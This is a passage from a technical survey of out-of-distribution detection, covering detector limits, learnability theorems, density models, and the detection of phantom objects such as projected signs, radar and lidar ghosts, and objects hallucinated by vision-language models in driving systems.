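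These are close to worst cases, since dogs resemble cats and a network needs few features to separate two or three classes. For networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues estimated how well the features could separate familiar from unfamiliar images. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on features from both kinds of image, labeled by source, and tested it on held-out images from the same sources. An ordinary detector is trained without the unfamiliar examples, so the oracle's result is an approximate ceiling for any score based on those features, though a nonlinear classifier might do better. Even for the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95.

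Most detectors fall well below that ceiling. Li and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to features that count towards the distance but don't help separate the two sources. They found the main directions of the combined familiar and unfamiliar features, kept between 32 and 256 of them, and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance. Across four ImageNet networks, the best choice raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made one transformer worse at detecting textures and wild plants, so a developer couldn't have chosen them without knowing which unfamiliar images the system would meet. ViM and relative Mahalanobis are designed to discount unhelpful directions using familiar images alone, but on the transformers they did little or no better than plain Mahalanobis distance.

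The comparison with the oracle may overstate what better detectors could gain, because a classifier that has seen examples from one unfamiliar dataset can learn to recognise that dataset without learning anything general about novelty. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured the difference by fitting a linear classifier in two ways: with unfamiliar training examples from the dataset used for testing, and with examples only from other unfamiliar datasets. The table gives average AUROCs over 11 networks for ImageNet and six network designs for CIFAR-100. For comparison, it includes a score based on distances to the class centres, which uses no unfamiliar examples.

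| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance score, no unfamiliar examples | 0.891 | 0.808 |
| Linear classifier, fitted on the test dataset | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Linear classifier, fitted on other datasets | 0.917 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, the classifier lost about three quarters of its advantage over the distance score when tested on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than the distance score, which uses no unfamiliar examples. This supports Li and colleagues' finding that the useful directions differ between datasets. It also means that a detector for unspecified novelty could not close most of the gap to the oracle, whatever its formula.

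Detectors still do worse than a trained classifier when familiar and unfamiliar inputs come from the same collection. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) trained networks on scanned documents with one type left out, then tested how well the missing type could be detected. For résumés, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.88, while a classifier trained to recognise the missing type from the network's responses reached 0.99. For scientific documents, the two scored 0.86 and 0.96. The gap was much larger for a group of text messages about Macintosh hardware, where the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the trained classifier 0.88. Balachandran sees this as another instance of the gap that Li and colleagues found. The document results also show that a detector can fall short of the trained classifier and still work fairly well.

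### Unsure about the label

Familiar images can be ambiguous. A photograph of a desk might show a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, all of which are ImageNet classes, so a good classifier should divide its probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet images with more than one valid label. Logit-based scores indicated more uncertainty for these images than for other familiar ones, and separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This test compares unfamiliar images with the hardest familiar ones, so it is weak evidence about average performance, but it shows that the scores respond to ambiguity much as they do to novelty.

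The opposite error occurs when an unfamiliar image strongly suggests one known label. Every logit score Li and colleagues tried performed close to chance on the "striped" category of the Textures dataset. They also tested 14 networks, including several pretrained on very large collections, on Textures, ImageNet-OOD and the iNaturalist plants. Softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and maximum logit, energy and entropy each averaged over 60%. The error rates on Textures are probably somewhat inflated, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found trained classes in about a quarter of its images, but such images are much rarer in the other two datasets.

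An alarm from a score with an FPR95 of 66.5% still multiplies the odds of novelty by 6.7, because the score flags 33.5% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones. But the developer can't tell in advance which unfamiliar objects will be among the two thirds it misses.

Zhang and Wischik give a formula that makes the mismatch precise. Detection by entropy H would be the best possible method if unfamiliar inputs followed the distribution

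p_out(x) ∝ exp(H(x)) · p_in(x)

Here p_in is the distribution of familiar inputs. With H measured in nats, an image that the classifier divides evenly between two labels has an entropy of 0.69. Relative to images that the classifier labels with certainty, such images are therefore twice as common under p_out as under p_in. But p_out is zero wherever p_in is zero, so it contains no new objects, only a larger share of ambiguous familiar ones. Entropy can also work well for other distributions if unfamiliar inputs become more common relative to familiar ones as entropy rises, but a classifier's training does not ensure this.

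### Do ensembles and outlier exposure solve the problem?

Many researchers expect a better measure of uncertainty to improve OOD detection. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, holds that OOD detection requires accurate epistemic uncertainty, the part due to limited training data, because unfamiliar inputs should fall outside the model's knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliarity cannot be the same thing. If a model were trained on unlimited familiar images, the uncertainty about its weights would vanish, and its epistemic uncertainty with it, but unfamiliar objects would still exist.

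They illustrated this with a single linear layer that used a pretrained network's features to classify images as airplanes, dogs or trucks. They estimated epistemic uncertainty with a Laplace approximation, which represents uncertainty about the layer's weights as a Gaussian distribution. As the number of training images grew, this distribution narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a layer with a single fixed set of weights.

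The thought experiment is convincing for a linear layer, because enough varied examples determine every weight, but it is weaker for a deep network. Unlimited photographs of airplanes, dogs and trucks determine the right outputs for such photographs, but many different sets of weights could produce those outputs and still give different outputs for a sofa. Separately trained networks in an ensemble might therefore still differ usefully on novel inputs. Whether they do depends on the networks, and Ulmer and Cinà warn that they often don't.

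*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to separate the two tasks. It shows that common epistemic measures, including mutual information, estimate regret, which is how much worse a model's prediction is than the best possible prediction for the same input. Suppose 60% of people call a blurred animal a cat and 40% call it a dog. If we take their labels as the truth, the best classifier answers "cat" and is wrong 40% of the time. A classifier that answers "dog" is wrong 60% of the time, so its regret is 20 percentage points. If the picture shows a sofa and the only available labels are "cat" and "dog", every answer is equally wrong, so the regret by this measure is zero.

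The best score for OOD detection is instead the likelihood ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x), which does not depend on the classifier's errors. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images labelled by many people. The methods ranked very differently on identifying regret than on OOD detection, and some near the top of one ranking were near the bottom of another. A method's success at detecting unfamiliar images is therefore poor evidence that it measures what the model has failed to learn, and vice versa.

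Outlier exposure targets novelty more directly, but it can make a network less accurate on known classes when the images change, which ordinary benchmarks don't measure. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without the outliers used in OpenOOD v1.5. The outliers improved detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. They also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes in distorted images and in photographs from two other collections. One likely reason is that some of these images resembled the outliers in style, so the network had learned to give them low confidence. This could be a bad trade for a car that should recognise pedestrians in fog. A different outlier collection might do less harm, but the developer would again have to anticipate which changes the system should recognise and which it should reject.

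### A better density model can be a worse detector

A model of the images' density p(x) seems to avoid the classifier's problem, since it describes familiar inputs directly. Li and colleagues object that p(x) is only half of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar puts inputs in the same order as

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

and p(x) alone doesn't determine this ratio. Their example uses single numbers in place of images. Familiar numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones have mean 2 and the same variance. The density model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an adjustable centre μ, and it flags numbers that it considers improbable.

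Setting μ = 0 describes the familiar numbers exactly. The OOD score then depends on distance from zero, so a familiar −2 gets the same score as an unfamiliar +2, and the AUROC is 0.855. Moving μ far to the left describes the familiar numbers very poorly, but larger numbers then always get higher OOD scores. This order is ideal because the likelihood ratio here, exp(2x − 2), also rises with x. The AUROC increases to 0.921.

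The wrong model wins only because its error happens to point the right way. If the unfamiliar numbers could also lie around −2, the results would be quite different:

| Density model | Unfamiliar around 2 | Unfamiliar around −2 | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0 (correct) | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Centred far to the left | 0.921 | 0.079 | 0.500 |

For the equal mix, the likelihood ratio rises with distance from zero in either direction, so the correct density model is also the best possible detector. The example proves that improving a density model need not improve detection, but it doesn't show that density is a poor choice when the direction of the shift is unknown. Zhang and Wischik similarly observe that scoring by p(x) amounts to using a likelihood ratio with a constant p_out, as if unfamiliar inputs were spread evenly over all possible images.

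Real models show the same tension. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that has the same spread in every direction. The Gaussians fit familiar features less and less well, while their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. A diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist plants as unfamiliar reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. It could often restore noisy pictures of textures accurately despite never training on that dataset, so its errors did not mark them as unfamiliar.

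A density model can also be too precise about differences that don't matter for the task. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures these frequencies correctly will assign any dog a much lower density than any cat, although both are familiar. Modeling only the broad categories would work better for detecting other species. But the right categories depend on what the developer means by "unfamiliar", which the training images don't define.

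### When can a detector be learned?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, turned the question of what familiar data can reveal into a series of theorems. They call a pairing of one familiar distribution with one unfamiliar distribution a domain. An algorithm A receives a sample S of n examples from the familiar distribution only, and must produce a rule that classifies familiar inputs and rejects unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable over a set of domains if, for every domain D in the set,

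E[R_D(A(S)) − min_h R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

R_D is the average loss from mistakes in domain D, and the minimum is taken over the rules h available to the algorithm (strictly, the greatest lower bound). In other words, with enough familiar examples, the algorithm must perform almost as well as the best available rule, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this over all possible domains, apart from trivial cases in which there is no real choice of when to reject. The difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose dark, blurred shapes make up 20% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones, while everything else is easy to sort. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, accepting the shapes causes errors on 4% of inputs and rejecting them causes errors on 18%. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting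 them causes errors on 20% and rejecting them causes errors on 10%. The familiar training examples are the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot learn from them which rule to choose.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends Fang and colleagues' impossibility results to AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. The normal distributions from the density example show why. The best score ranks larger numbers as stranger if the unfamiliar numbers lie around 2, and smaller numbers as stranger if they lie around −2. The familiar numbers are the same in both cases, and no single score can reach the best AUROC of 0.921 in both.

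Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, a detector may not be able to learn to tell them apart. Any finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and a gap might contain either unfamiliar inputs or familiar ones that the sample missed. Fang and colleagues proved this for rules of limited complexity. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) removed that restriction and, in doing so, disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

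Stronger conditions do make detection possible:

- **A gap.** Every unfamiliar input lies more than some distance τ from every familiar one. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this suffices, although the number of examples needed can't be fixed in advance unless the familiar inputs lie in a region of bounded size.
- **Smoothness.** The two kinds of input do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly. The same qualification about the number of examples applies.
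- **Compatibility.** When only finitely many familiar distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, one rule can come as close as desired to both the lowest false-alarm loss and the lowest missed-detection loss, for every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it.

The gap condition corresponds roughly to far OOD. Fang and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour detection then converges on the right answer under suitable conditions. They add that near OOD may involve overlap and so may not be learnable, and they leave a full theory of it open.

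Whether a gap exists depends on how the system represents the image. No clear photograph of a dog is also a photograph of a cat, so the two may be well separated as pictures. But dogs and cats nearly coincided in the features of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. A detector that uses those features lacks the separation the theorem requires, however many images the developer collects.

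The theorems also concern guarantees across whole sets of possible worlds, and a detector can do well in the world it encounters without such a guarantee. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as the separation that many detectors rely on. A positive theorem isn't always useful either. Fang and colleagues show that, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, suitable fully connected networks can learn detection if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but even a CIFAR-sized image can take 256^3072 different values, so a guarantee that holds only after an algorithm has seen a fair share of them would have no practical use.

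### What better networks can add

The most optimistic reply is that good classifiers learn much more than their labels require. Vaze, Han and colleagues argued in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) that better classifiers are better at detecting new classes, and Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan made a similar case for large-scale pretraining in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). This answers part of the three-class example. A network trained to tell a hundred dog breeds apart needs many more features than one trained to tell cats from trucks, and some of those features will probably distinguish animals it has never seen.

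Li and colleagues' own results partly support this reply. They tested softmax confidence on 54 networks and found that, among the weak and middling ones, AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy. Above roughly 75% accuracy, results on ImageNet-OOD varied more and depended heavily on pretraining. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did especially well, but, as with SSB-hard, their pretraining data may have included the "unfamiliar" objects. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) likewise reports that reasonable accuracy generally helps detection, while further gains from elaborate training methods sometimes harm it. In that comparison, the particular pairing of network and detector accounted for over 20% of the variation in results.

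Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining is useful, but they object that it reduces the error slowly and leaves the best ordinary detector below the oracle at every size they tested. That seems to describe their results accurately, though Lee and Kang's experiment suggests that the remaining gap to the oracle is a poor measure of how much improvement is possible.

### Using an imperfect score

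A score that fails to measure novelty might still be useful if it measures something else that matters. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested this on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They trained classifiers on two clinical datasets, one labelled normal or abnormal and the other labelled normal, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. They then altered the test recordings in ways that could happen in a hospital, such as by changing the sampling rate, swapping channels or filtering out some frequencies.

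Softmax confidence, energy, ODIN and ASH mostly failed to distinguish altered recordings from originals. Scores from a generative model did considerably better, and improved as the alterations became more severe. Yet both kinds of score helped predict the classifier's accuracy. The classifier's scores served as a proxy for its uncertainty about the diagnosis. Bomatter and Gouk found that combining them with the generative model's scores gave better protection than either kind alone.

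This is good evidence for separating unfamiliarity from error. It also counts against dismissing generative models as a group, at least for this kind of signal. But the alterations didn't change any patient's diagnosis, so the experiment tests covariate shift and doesn't show how the scores would respond to a disease missing from training. Brain recordings also differ from photographs, on which likelihood models have often done badly.

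Another way to use an imperfect detector is to narrow the range of unfamiliar inputs it must find. Zhang and Wischik recommend choosing a distribution to stand in for unfamiliar inputs, then scoring each input by the likelihood ratio between that distribution and the familiar one. For a factory camera, the stand-in might consist of images taken through dirty lenses, images taken in poor lighting and images of damaged parts. Li and colleagues similarly acknowledge that an extra "unknown" class can work if its examples represent what the system will encounter.

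Defining more narrowly what a detector should find also helps a system respond. Jaziri and colleagues examined several detectors for CIFAR-10 and found that their scores separated familiar images from butterflies, digits, flipped images and deliberately altered images, but the scores of these four groups overlapped heavily. A single score could therefore flag an image without indicating whether to clean it, discard it or collect more training data. They also prove that, for almost any single score, other input distributions produce exactly the same spread of scores as the familiar one. For example, if cars facing left and right receive the same scores, a stream of only left-facing cars will look normal. That change is harmless, so the proof matters in practice only when a score doesn't reflect a difference that the developer cares about.

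This approach is less useful on roads than in factories. Li and colleagues single out autonomous driving as a setting where unfamiliar inputs are certain to appear and differ each time. Developers can collect examples of fog, dirty lenses and unusual animals and test a detector on each, but a detector trained on any such list will still encounter objects missing from it.

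## Can these scores tell whether an input corresponds to anything real?

An input may or may not be novel, and a real object may or may not lie behind it, which gives four cases:

| | A real object is there | No such object is there |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar appearance | A pedestrian crossing the road | A pedestrian projected onto the road |
| Unfamiliar appearance | An overturned lorry | An unusual streak of light caused by the lens |

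A perfect novelty score would separate the top row from the bottom row, flagging the lorry and the lens artefact and accepting the pedestrian and the projection. But a car has to separate the columns, because it needs to stop for the pedestrian and the lorry. If it treated every flagged input as unreal, it would drive into the lorry. Slowing down for every flagged input is safer, but it doesn't help with the projection, which looks familiar and may not be flagged.

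A detected object can also fail to be real in more than one way. A phantom is the appearance of an object where no such object exists. For example, a projected pedestrian appears where nobody is standing, and a radar echo can place a real pedestrian several metres from their actual position. A stop sign on a billboard is a real picture, but it doesn't apply to traffic. A detector that labels an unknown object as a known one makes a different mistake, because something solid is still there.

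### Why the same image gets the same score

Treat the camera as a function g that turns a scene s into an image x = g(s), and an OOD score as a function f of that image. If two scenes produce the same image, they must also get the same score:

g(s₁) = g(s₂) implies f(g(s₁)) = f(g(s₂))

This holds for softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance and the features of the largest foundation model, because x is the only information about the scene that any of them receives. More training doesn't change this. At best, any method can estimate from the image how often such images come from real objects. If one in a million pedestrian-like images came from a projection, a well-calibrated method would give all of them a 99.9999% chance of being real, including the projection.

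In practice, two scenes rarely produce exactly the same image. A projection may be too bright, or the texture of the road may show through it. If the images differ by a small amount δ, their scores differ by approximately

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · δ

The gradient ∇f(x) therefore weights each difference. As a simplified example, suppose a projected pedestrian differs from a real one by 3 units of brightness and has the same shape. A score with a weight of 0 on brightness and 2 on shape doesn't change, while a score with a weight of 1 on brightness and 2 on shape changes by 3.

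Ordinary training tends to produce scores that don't respond to brightness. Pedestrians in the training set appear in sunshine, shade and headlights, so a good classifier learns to ignore brightness. A score that does respond to it still doesn't identify the cause, since a real person in a reflective jacket is also unusually bright. To distinguish that person from a bright input that corresponds to nothing real, a system needs labelled examples of both or another measurement on which they differ.

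### Projected pedestrians and road signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested whether two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADASs), the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver, would treat pictures of objects as real objects. On a closed road, the Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian, slowing from 18 to 14 miles an hour. It also stopped in the middle of a road for a stop sign that appeared briefly in an advertisement on a screen. The Mobileye device issued false notifications about projected road signs.

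The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, so it could in principle have noticed that the pedestrian had no body. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car trusts the camera even when the other sensors detect nothing. This is a guess about proprietary software, but such a policy would make sense. If p is the probability that the pedestrian is real, and hitting a pedestrian is C times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever

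p > 1 / (1 + C)

For C = 1,000, that means braking whenever the probability is above about 0.1%. Suppose the camera image alone makes the odds 10,000 to 1 that the pedestrian is real. Suppose also that radar misses 10% of real pedestrians and correctly detects nothing for 95% of projections. A missing echo then multiplies the odds by 0.10 / 0.95, which lowers them to about 1,050 to 1. The car should still brake, even though its radar detected nothing.

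Nassi and colleagues showed that detectors in use at the time accepted phantoms. They did not calculate novelty scores for the phantoms, so their experiments do not show how an OOD score would have ranked them. The experiments also do not identify the cause of unexplained braking on public roads.

### A check trained on phantoms

Nassi and colleagues also built a countermeasure, GhostBusters, which uses only the camera. After a detector finds a road sign, four small neural networks each examine one aspect of it, and a fifth combines their results.

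| Aspect | What the network receives | What can reveal a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Light | The brightness of the sign | A projection emits more light than a painted sign reflects |
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign masked out | The sign is somewhere signs do not belong |
| Surface | The sign in full colour | Bricks or leaves show through the picture |
| Depth | Apparent motion between frames | The sign and its background shift together as the car moves |

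In testing, GhostBusters, which combines four networks, caught 99.4% of phantom signs without rejecting any real ones. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%, also with no false positives. Using four networks probably helps because a projection that looks right in one respect often looks wrong in another.

The method works because projected signs and real ones produce different images, and because its networks learned those differences from labelled examples of both. This trained reality check resembles the approach that Zhang and Wischik recommend, with projections standing in for unfamiliar inputs, but it cannot respond to an overturned lorry. A novelty detector, by contrast, would stop flagging projections if a developer added thousands of them to its training set, although they would be no more real than before.

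The false-positive rate of zero calls for some caution. The researchers chose the threshold that produced it, and their images came from night-time drives past real signs and projections on nine surfaces. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, finding no false positives would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, a car that passes hundreds of signs a day could reject a real one every week or two.

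### Confident labels on unrecognisable images

Classifiers can also confidently label meaningless inputs other than random noise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that an ImageNet network would label with high confidence. They had hoped for recognisable pictures but found abstract patterns, which the network labelled as everyday objects with a median confidence of 88%, about the same as for natural photographs. Images resembling television static were harder to find and had a median confidence of only 22%, but confidence reached at least 99% for 45 of the thousand classes.

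Many of the patterns contained some feature of the class. The "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Some patterns repeated the same element many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the confidence slightly. The network seems to have added up evidence for a class regardless of whether the parts formed a whole object.

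Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, and so divides all possible images among its classes. The region it assigns to starfish can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. They suggested that a model of p(x), the probability of the image itself, could help by showing that images in the rest of that region are improbable. Models of p(x) later failed on images such as house numbers, which makes this approach less promising.

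Retraining with an extra class for these images had mixed results. It did not help a digit classifier, even after 15 rounds. For the ImageNet network, median confidence in newly found patterns fell from 88% to 12%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the new class. People had made these pictures with the same pattern-generating technique, and the network had apparently learned to recognise the technique, so being put in the new class is weak evidence about whether a picture shows anything.

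Newer networks have the same weakness. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, found almost blank images that a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer classified with median confidences of 98.0% and 99.6%. A longer search after retraining with an extra class found images that received even higher confidence. Freiberger (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, found that CLIP can give a single unrecognisable image high scores for many unrelated descriptions. All these images came from deliberate searches, and a camera is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

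Scores based on a network's features can do better than scores based on its outputs. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 photographs heavily while keeping a ResNet-18's label unchanged. Five people in a small pilot recognised 85% of the originals but only 8% of the most altered images, while the network still gave the original label with almost complete confidence. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, Mahalanobis distance, which uses features, detected all of the altered images, while softmax confidence and energy detected none.

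Here the altered images differed from ordinary ones in the network's features, so a score based on those features could detect them. The result held only partly for a small vision transformer, where Mahalanobis distance caught only 43% to 50%. Borji also found that images designed to evade the detector could do so completely. Even a correct alarm would show only that the features were unusual, as they might also be for a real overturned lorry.

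### Ghosts in radar and lidar

A second kind of sensor can reveal that an apparent object is only a flat picture, but radar and lidar can also detect objects that aren't there. Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues explain in *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2021) that automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, so walls, parked cars and guard rails can reflect it like mirrors. The radar estimates an object's distance from the signal's total travel time and its direction from where the signal returns.

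Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 m straight ahead, and a wall runs alongside the road 3 m to the right. The pedestrian's mirror image is behind the wall, 11.7 m from the radar. If the signal bounces off the wall both ways, the radar places a ghost at the mirror image. If it bounces off the wall on the way out but returns directly, it arrives from straight ahead after travelling 21.7 m. The radar calculates distance as half the path length, or 10.8 m, so it places a ghost just behind the real pedestrian. A ghost can move with the pedestrian and may look like ordinary radar data from a person.

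Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can identify some of these ghosts. An earlier labelling method for the same recordings used lidar to locate barriers and marked every radar point behind one as a ghost. This method would identify the ghost behind the wall but miss the one at 10.8 m. Kraus and colleagues therefore labelled 111 recordings by hand and marked about 100,000 radar points as ghosts, compared with about 600,000 from real objects.

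A network can also learn to recognise radar ghosts from labelled examples, though not very reliably. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020) reports a recall of 56% and a precision of 53%. If a car discarded every point that network classified as a ghost, nearly half of the discarded points would not be ghosts, and some might belong to real people.

Lidar produces ghosts when its pulses reflect off glass. Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) note in *Ghost-FWL* that more sensitive lidars have made the problem worse because they also pick up weak reflections. An ordinary lidar reports only the distances at which the returning light peaks, so they recorded the light's full rise and fall over time and trained a network to classify each peak as an object, glass, a ghost or noise. Removing the predicted ghosts cut false pedestrian detections from 67.9% to 1.34%.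 The recordings came from ten places with a lot of glass, so the 67.9% is not typical of ordinary streets. Like GhostBusters, the method needs labelled phantoms and a measurement in which they look different from real objects.

Requiring an object to appear in several successive frames removes phantoms that are brief flashes or random noise, but it delays detection, and a car at 100 km/h covers 14 m in half a second. It doesn't remove a steady projection, and a lidar ghost can also last as long as the glass and the reflected object stay in view. Tracking software may then carry the ghost from frame to frame. The same-image argument also applies to video, with x as the whole clip. More frames help only if they record something that differs between the real scene and the phantom, such as how near and far surfaces shift as the car moves.

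### Real objects in misleading settings

Depth sensors are little help with a stop sign on a billboard, because the billboard is a solid object and is where it appears to be. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues studied such cases in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), after Tesla drivers reported cars braking for billboard stop signs and reacting to unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck. They recreated both situations in a driving simulator, along with strange objects such as elephants and boats.

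The study compared three monitors. One scored the object detector's uncertainty, and another measured the Mahalanobis distance between the detector's features and those from ordinary drives. In the third, a vision model listed and briefly described the objects in view, and a language model reasoned about whether any of them could mislead the car.

| Monitor | Billboard stop signs caught | Traffic lights on trucks caught | Strange objects caught | False alarms |
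|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty score | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |

Mahalanobis distance and the language model had similar false-alarm rates, but the language model caught three times as many billboard signs. The features of a stop sign and a billboard are both familiar, and the problem is how they are combined. The test included only 16 billboard signs and counted a sign as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while the sign was in view.

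Most of the language model's errors came from the descriptions it received. With perfect descriptions, it caught every anomaly and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%. In one scene, the vision model described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. That is the more dangerous mistake, because a car that acted on that description could drive through the junction without stopping. Rearranging the descriptions also reversed the language model's verdict in two of the examples that Elhafsi and colleagues examined.

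The language model caught only 9% of the object detector's mistakes, with a false-alarm rate of 42%, while the uncertainty score caught 80%, with a false-alarm rate of 46%. The two monitors detect different problems, and a car would need both.

Later work tried to speed up such monitors by comparing a pretrained model's feature vectors, called embeddings, with those from earlier drives. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on the same kinds of scene and found that embeddings of the raw scene descriptions did not outperform GPT-4V, a model that reasons about images directly.

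In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) compared small patches of each image using DINOv2. Their method detected 57% of the strange objects but only 4% of the billboard signs, with false alarms on about a third of ordinary frames in both tests. They conclude that it responds mainly to "visual novelty". Comparing whole objects instead of patches, and filtering out small detections, raised billboard detection to 17%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that reasons about images, detected 12% of the signs.

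These results come from simulated scenes and models that newer ones have surpassed, so current models may do better. But *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025), which gives the example of a car mistaking a full moon for a traffic light, also found that simply prompting a vision-language model was unreliable. It therefore used a more structured reasoning process, with people checking some of the results, to create training data for a smaller model.

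A different approach is to judge the car's action instead of the scene. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, point out that a car can respond well or badly to the same odd scene. In their monitor, a vision-language model processes the video up to 2.5 seconds before the outcome and predicts what the car should do. The monitor then compares that prediction with the car's actual movement.

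On 235 computer-generated clips, this method caught 77% of inappropriate actions, compared with 54% for a model that evaluated the video in one step. It also wrongly flagged 12% of appropriate actions, up from 7%. The approach is promising because a car that drives past a stop sign pictured on a billboard has behaved correctly, however odd the scene looks. But it relies on the model to interpret the scene correctly. A model that mistook the picture for a real sign would classify driving past it as inappropriate.

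### Models that report absent objects

Vision-language models can also report objects that are not there. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched billions of web images for pictures in which a model would wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether it could see a particular object. Across three models and 380 kinds of object, it found more than 950,000 such images, in over 19,000 groups of similar pictures. A separate object detector automatically checked that the object was absent. When people reviewed a sample, they found the object in 5.2% of the images, could not decide in 7.8%, and confirmed that it was absent in the remaining 87%.

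Some errors followed obvious associations, such as predicting a cello in a picture of sheet music. Others were harder to explain. One model predicted leopards in pictures of beads, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern. These were existing images from the web, unlike the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues found, and many were ordinary photographs that need not look novel.

Augustin and colleagues then built a benchmark of 1,341 images without the named object and about as many with it. GPT-4o-mini did best, with 86.3% accuracy overall, but it reported the object in 23.3% of the images that lacked it. The benchmark deliberately contains images that had misled other models, so this error should be much less frequent on ordinary pictures. Fine-tuning one of the original models on similar examples raised its accuracy from 56.4% to 68.0% but slightly worsened its results on some other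 tasks.

Researchers have looked inside these models for a sign that they are describing something they did not see. One idea is that a model pays less attention to the image when it names an absent object. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, show that average attention is a misleading guide. Models tend to mention absent objects later in a description, when attention to the image is lower for every word. Invented figures show how this can reverse the comparison:

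| | Attention early in the description | Attention late in the description | Share mentioned early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects present | 10 | 4 | 80% | 8.8 |
| Objects absent | 11 | 5 | 20% | 6.2 |

Absent objects receive more attention at each stage, but their average is lower because most of them come late. Zohrabi and colleagues found this kind of reversal in a real model. Their method accounts for an object's position and how often the description repeats it, and also uses finer details of the model's attention and confidence. Using it to choose between candidate descriptions reduced the number of absent objects more than earlier methods did. The method learns from descriptions in which the absent objects are already labelled, so, like GhostBusters, it is trained to detect one kind of phantom.

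## Do the methods find unknown objects in road scenes?

An image classifier gives every picture a label, so there is always a prediction to score. A car's camera captures dozens of objects at once, and the system has to detect an unknown object before any score can flag it. Object detectors often miss unknown objects because they learn to ignore whatever lies outside their trained classes. Recent methods are good at sorting the boxes a detector draws into known and unknown objects, but they can't recover an object the detector missed. Networks that label every pixel avoid this problem, and the best of them score very well on small datasets of unusual objects on roads.

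### How an unknown object disappears

According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), a detector typically starts with about 1,000 candidate boxes per image, drops those whose confidence is below a threshold, and in many designs also removes boxes that overlap a better one. The system computes an OOD score only for the boxes that remain.

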